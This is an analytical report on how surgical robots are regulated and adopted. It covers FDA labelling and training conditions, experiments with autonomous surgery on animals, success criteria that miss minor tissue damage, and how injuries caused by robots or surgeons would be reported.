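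In 2021 the FDA said that studies of robots for new uses in cancer treatment should follow patients for the long term and have rules for stopping early. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (2021) objected that these demands were onerous and that manufacturers were offering a better surgical tool, not a cancer therapy. The objection has some merit, since scalpel makers don't have to provide survival data. But the cervical cancer trial showed that the way a surgeon reaches a tumour can affect survival.

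In December 2025 the FDA cleared one da Vinci model for nipple-sparing mastectomy. Critics have since petitioned the agency to withdraw clearance for that use, arguing that its benefits are unproven.

An earlier decision shows that the FDA's binding requirements on labelling and training can be quite specific. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024) reproduces the conditions the agency set when it authorized a small surgical robot made by Virtual Incision. The labelling must list the operations for which the robot has been found safe, with clinical justification, and describe a device-specific training programme. The company may supply the robot only to facilities that run this programme and ensure that users complete it.

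The label must also summarize the safety data that the company collects after the robot goes on sale, and the company must update the label to reflect the outcomes. Surgeons could learn from this summary about damage that emerged only in ordinary use, but it would leave out most minor damage if the company relied on surgeons to report it.

The FDA does not accredit or supervise surgeons' training. It expects manufacturers to have adequate training programmes for new and experienced users, and leaves the rest to hospitals, doctors and professional societies. The variation in training that surgeons described in 2013 could therefore persist even if every manufacturer met that expectation.

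*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* (RAPS) reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The last request matters for minor damage because a manufacturer can inspect an animal's bowel for small burns after a test operation, which a surgeon cannot do with a patient who has gone home. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

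### Conditions for adoption

The table lists conditions surgeons might set before adopting a robot they control. "Behaviour" means adoption followed the condition or changed with it. "Stated preference only" means surgeons named the condition but did not demonstrably wait for it. "Neither" means the evidence does not show that surgeons insist on the condition, though many would no doubt welcome it.

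| Condition | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has a robot | Behaviour | Use in Michigan rose quickly once hospitals started robotic programmes |
| The robot helps with difficult operations | Behaviour | Australian surgeons used it more for complex procedures than they used laparoscopy |
| The hospital expects to gain patients | Behaviour, by hospitals | Robotic operations were more common in competitive markets |
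| No strong evidence of serious harm | Behaviour | Surgeons cut back on minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer after a trial |
| Benefit to patients | Stated preference only | Surgeons named benefits in 2013, but adoption came before the main trials |
| Controls that are easy to learn | Stated preference only | Users called the controls difficult but kept using the robot |
| Comfort for the surgeon | Stated preference only | Surgeons report discomfort in laparoscopy, but the hernia trial found no better posture with the robot |
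| Randomized evidence of safety | Neither | Robots were in wide use before the trials reported |
| A full record of minor injuries | Neither | No such record exists |
| A sense of touch | Neither | Surgeons did without it for more than two decades |
| Low cost | Neither | Hospitals bear the cost, and use grew despite it |
| Shorter operations | Neither | Use in hernia repair grew although robotic repairs took longer in the trial |
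| Uniform training | Neither | Robots spread while training varied between hospitals |
| Trainees' demand for robots | Neither | Plausible, but hard to separate from competition and access |
| Legal protection | Neither | Use grew while patients were suing |

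## Surgeons' willingness to use robots that act on their own

Surgeons did not wait for trials or a full record of small injuries before adopting robots that they steer themselves. They may be slower to accept autonomous functions, in which a robot carries out part of an operation without the surgeon steering each movement, because they would be accountable for movements they did not make. Few surgeons have faced that choice, because robots do little on their own in operating rooms today and the more ambitious experiments have used animal organs, live animals and models.

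### Levels of autonomy and what is in use

Researchers often use a six-level scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017:

- Level 0: the surgeon controls every movement directly.
- Level 1: the robot assists, for instance by steadying or limiting a movement, while the surgeon stays in continuous control.
- Level 2: the robot carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts and can stop.
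- Level 3: the robot proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves.
- Level 4: the robot makes decisions during the operation under a surgeon's supervision.
- Level 5: the robot operates without a surgeon.

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, place surgical robots almost entirely at Level 1. Exceptions include some orthopaedic robots, which mill bone along a plan the surgeon has approved, and the AquaBeam robot, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet inside a boundary the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. A fixed plan works well for bone, which keeps its shape, but is less suited to bowel, which slides and stretches during surgery.

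Some software now controls the surgeon's view rather than acting on tissue. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an official in the FDA's device centre, gives two examples. Moon Surgical's Maestro robot moves the camera automatically to keep a chosen instrument centred, and a Covidien product marks the point on the screen where an instrument left the view. The marker could help prevent minor damage, since many mechanical injuries happen outside the frame. A camera that follows one instrument could make such damage more likely if it leaves a parked grasper out of sight.

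### Eight gallbladders outside the body

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known experiment on soft tissue. The team trained a robot to clip and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, which is one phase of a gallbladder removal. The team worked on organs from dead pigs, and the robot succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had been used in training.

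The software has two layers. The upper layer takes in the video and produces a short instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower layer turns that instruction into movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately set up a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

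ZME Science reports that the robot completed all 17 steps each time but had to correct itself about six times per procedure. In one example on the project page, the clip applier closes in on both tubes when it should clip only one, and the software redirects it. If a surgeon had done this in a patient, it would count as a near miss.

This design could help hospitals count near misses, which staff rarely report. The software sets a flag whenever it switches from a task to a correction, so a log of the flags would give a partial count. The log would be a poor count of damage, however, because many flags would mark only minor problems such as a misaligned gripper, and the software would not set a flag for a tear it did not recognize.

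Eight successes are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate, since a robot that failed in 30% of operations would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that its robot was about 41% slower than a surgeon, though the instruments used in that comparison did not really clip or cut.

The abstract and project page give success rates, times and corrections, but no count of tissue damage. Dead organs would have hidden much of that damage. The most common consequence of error in the robotic rectal operations that Boal and colleagues scored was a slow ooze of blood, and an organ without circulation can't bleed. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reports that the team changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dye. The dye tests whether the software still works when tissue looks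 bloody, not whether the robot makes tissue bleed. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* quotes a similar objection from *The Guardian*, that dead organs do not test how a robot reacts to breathing, movement and blood. It also quotes John McGrath, a British expert on robotic surgery, who called the results impressive but thought clinical use was a long way off.

### Four live rabbits

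Live animals are a harder test. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, had joined bowel in live pigs by 2022, but it needed marked tissue and a fixed plan. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead used a learned policy, software that imitates recorded operations. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary laparoscopic instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They then ran the policy on two robotic arms in four other rabbits, with electrosurgery switched on.

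The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. It took between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up the cutting instrument and burn through the tissue. In the fourth rabbit, a safety mechanism stopped the robot at the hand-over because one arm was in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the arm's controller and not to the learned policy, but a hospital would count it as a failure in either case.

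The software was supposed to recognize the phase of the operation from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key. This puts the experiment at about Level 2.

Yee and colleagues took measurements related to safety, but none of them measures minor damage. The instrument shafts never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres from the point where they entered the body, against a limit of 5 millimetres, but this concerns strain on the abdominal wall. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed whenever the policy switched on the current, which doesn't show how far the heat spread. All four rabbits survived for a week without any visible abnormality, though a small burn on neighbouring bowel could have healed in that time.

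*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes the other live-animal experiment of that year, in which surgeons steered humanoid robots, which had no autonomy, through two gallbladder removals in live pigs.

### A torn bowel could count as a success

Whether researchers notice small injuries depends on how they define success. The clearest example is *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), in which a robot learned to pick up bowel and hold it under tension, a task in which graspers can tear it. The tests included 15 trials on pig bowel outside the body. Two medical students and a surgical resident reviewed each attempt and labelled its final frame. An attempt succeeded if two graspers held the bowel with enough tension at the end, so it would still have counted as a success if the robot had torn the outer layer along the way.

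Clipping tasks have similar criteria. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), an attempt to place the first clip succeeds if the robot pulls the gallbladder, closes the clip around the correct tube, leaves the clip in place and withdraws. These criteria do not mention injury to nearby tissue.

These choices are reasonable at an early stage, when the main problem is getting a robot to finish the task. Nelson and colleagues built GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots trained on data from more than 50 institutions. It completed a suturing test in 25% of trials, while every other model they tested scored zero. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot held the thread for a surgeon sewing a physical model. It managed 23 of 25 stitches, and someone had to correct the other two by hand. But as completion rates approach 100%, they no longer show whether a robot is gentle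 or rough. The reviewers who labelled the bowel trials could have recorded tears from the same videos with little extra work.

### What patients, the public and surgeons say

More than half of the participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* were willing to have an operation in which the robot did some of the work by itself. They were more willing to let the robot control the instruments than make surgical decisions, and they wanted the surgeon to stay in the room. The public seems to have similar preferences. The 1,221 people who answered a web survey in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* were more positive about surgeon-controlled and semi-autonomous robots than about fully autonomous ones. About three-quarters of them had a college degree, so they were not typical of the population.

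Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, surveyed 197 health workers and potential patients. Those with a positive attitude to surgical robots were much more willing to take part in robotic surgery. This is unsurprising, and it does not show what would change an unwilling person's mind.

These surveys are weak evidence about surgeons, because they either leave surgeons out or mix them with other groups. They also mostly measure attitudes to imagined machines. Someone asked about an "autonomous robot" may picture anything from a camera that moves itself to an operating room without a surgeon. Developers know that the wording matters. According to *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), Goldberg and Guthart proposed "augmented dexterity" as a more palatable term than "supervised autonomy". Guthart was chief executive of Intuitive for many years, so he had a commercial interest in a term that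 surgeons would accept.

Surgeons have used autonomous functions only for narrow tasks, such as milling bone to an approved plan. Those who use these robots have shown that they will hand over a movement when they have set its limits in advance, but not that they would let software decide where to cut near the bowel. In its white paper on digital surgery, the surgeons' society SAGES supports thorough evaluation of high-risk technologies and lighter requirements for low-risk ones, which is consistent with this caution.

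### Override, warnings, error rates and liability

Surgeons have good reasons to want four things from an autonomous function, whether or not they would insist on them in practice.

The most obvious safeguard is an override. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon could take back control at any moment. But Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. The controller in that experiment limited instrument speed to 50 millimetres per second. At that speed, if a surgeon took half a second to notice a wrong movement and stop it, the instrument could travel 2.5 centimetres, far enough to tear a loop of bowel. An override is therefore better at keeping a small injury from becoming a large one than at preventing it altogether.

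A warning of uncertainty would give the surgeon more time. When the rabbit team tested its phase-recognition software on a dead rabbit, the software typically indicated within about 11 seconds that the operation had reached its final phase, cutting. A robot that acted on this result could have cut too early. Software that detected that the images were unfamiliar could have stopped and alerted the surgeon.

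Surgeons would also want proven error rates, and prediction accuracy, the usual measure in machine learning, is a poor substitute. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software in a simulator. As they let more of the image-processing network adapt to the training data, the software predicted the surgeon's movements slightly better, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Only tests in which the robot acts can reveal such problems, and rare failures require many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 operations, a developer needs about 3,000 operations in a row without one.

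Minor damage is also hard to compare between robots and surgeons because surgeons' own rate is unknown. If surgeons report three in ten of their bowel tears and a developer finds all of its robot's tears on video, a robot that causes half as many tears as surgeons do will still look worse. Under-reporting by surgeons could therefore delay the use of a safer robot. A developer that counted only completed tasks would make the opposite error, because its robot would seem to cause no tears.

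Liability is the least settled of the four. In the United States, a patient could sue the surgeon for poor supervision, the hospital for letting an untrained surgeon use the function, and the manufacturer for a defective product. In *Taylor*, which involved a robot with no autonomy, the company's witness blamed the surgeon. The European Union has gone further, with a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient injured by an autonomous function could use the directive to seek the robot's logs, which might also show that the surgeon was not at fault.

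### The bowel tear when software moves the grasper

In the example of the bowel tear, the surgeon moved a parked grasper and its tip scraped a loop of bowel. Suppose instead that software was using that grasper to hold tissue aside and moved it without a command. The tear is the same, and the surgeon closes it with one stitch.

Whether the scrape counts as a malfunction then depends largely on what the manufacturer promised on the label. It does if the manufacturer promised that the software keeps the grasper away from the bowel. If the manufacturer promised only that the software helps to hold tissue while the surgeon supervises, the robot may have worked as described, and attention shifts to the surgeon who did not stop it.

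| System | Surgeon moved the grasper | Software broke its specification | Software met its specification, but the surgeon failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassIntra | Grade II | Grade II | Grade II |
| US hospital's device report | Only on the broad reading of "preclude" | Only on the broad reading | Only on the broad reading |
| US manufacturer's device report | Only on the broad reading | Yes, as a malfunction, if the company learns of it and a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury | Only on the broad reading |
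| EU serious incident | Probably not, unless the robot's ergonomics contributed | Probably yes | Uncertain; poor ergonomics or instructions could make it one |
| NHS learning system, England | Yes, probably as low harm | Yes, probably as low harm | Yes, probably as low harm |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column shows the main change. A tear made by a properly working grasper is mostly not reportable under device law, but it becomes a reportable malfunction when software causes it by departing from the specification. This gives manufacturers a reason to promise less on their labels, since they will then have fewer malfunctions to report. The FDA reviews labels and could insist on specific claims.

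A single report would also be more useful when a robot acts on its own, because every robot with the same software version could make the same movement in similar circumstances. If the software dragged a grasper across the bowel, one well-documented tear could justify correcting every robot with that version, whereas the same lapse by a surgeon may concern only that surgeon.

### Whether surgeons would report a robot's errors

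The evidence is indirect and mixed. Surgeons may find it easier to report damage when they can blame the machine. Malfunctions are far more common in the FDA's injury reports than in Pennsylvania's, probably because hospitals contact the manufacturer mainly when they suspect the device. If software moves the grasper, hospitals will suspect the device more often.

On the other hand, a supervising surgeon can be at fault for not stopping the robot, and might therefore prefer to stitch the tear and write nothing, for the same reasons that staff in other fields have held back device reports that might reveal a user error. A surgeon who has stopped following the grasper closely could also miss the scrape. Agler lists loss of situational awareness among the risks of autonomy, along with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

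Surgeons might plausibly report clear software errors more readily than their own, and damage around a hand-over of control less readily. Around a hand-over, even the surgeon may not know whether a person or the robot was in control, but the robot's log could show which. In the rabbit experiment, the logs showed that instruments exceeded the 5-millimetre limit only while a person was steering. A hospital could test this guess by comparing such logs and the video with its incident reports.

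### Reports about devices with AI

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the head. Surgeons rely on its software to avoid damage they cannot see, although it is not a robot. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and November 2025 the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said there was no credible evidence that the device or its AI had caused the injuries.

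A rise from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but the reports can't establish that the algorithm was responsible. More surgeons may have used the device after 2021, and lawsuits can prompt reports. The older tracking hardware or a setup mistake could also cause the device to show an instrument in the wrong place. To separate these causes, investigators would need the software version in each case and the number of operations done with and without the new software.

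The injuries that drew attention were also serious, including strokes and a punctured skull base. A navigation error that caused a scrape inside the nose would probably have gone unreported, like most small injuries from other instruments. Database reports will therefore give late and incomplete warning of harm from autonomous robots too, unless the robots' own recordings supplement them.

### The FDA workshop of December 2026

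The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 excludes autonomous robots, which the agency discussed separately at a public workshop on December 2 and 3. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience with robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate from a distance, to help the agency evaluate the benefits and risks of such devices. RAPS reported that the workshop dealt with both their safety and their promise. A workshop cannot change reporting duties, so the existing thresholds still apply to damage caused by autonomous functions.

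Agler described the agency's approach in more detail in a talk four months earlier. She told developers that adding autonomy can move a device from the middle risk class to the highest, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective instead of comparing it with an existing product. To reduce the new risks, she suggested validating the algorithm and testing the device with users, on the bench, in animals and in patients. Her list does not include collecting reports of damage once hospitals are using the device.

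Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an FDA discussion paper of August 18, 2026 that covers monitoring after approval and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build more specific ones. GR00T-H is a foundation model, so the discussion paper's ideas could eventually affect surgical robots. Surgeons are also interested in monitoring after approval. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) included linking this surveillance to AI monitoring and digital feedback.

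A surgeon operating remotely from another city depends on the local team to notice damage outside the camera's view. If the surgeon is not formally affiliated with the patient's hospital, what the surgeon sees may not start the hospital's deadline for a device report.

The FDA could collect better data by building on the labelling conditions it set for Virtual Incision's robot. For an autonomous function, it could also require the company to have independent reviewers check a random sample of recorded operations for small tears and burns, so that the count would not depend on the supervising surgeon.
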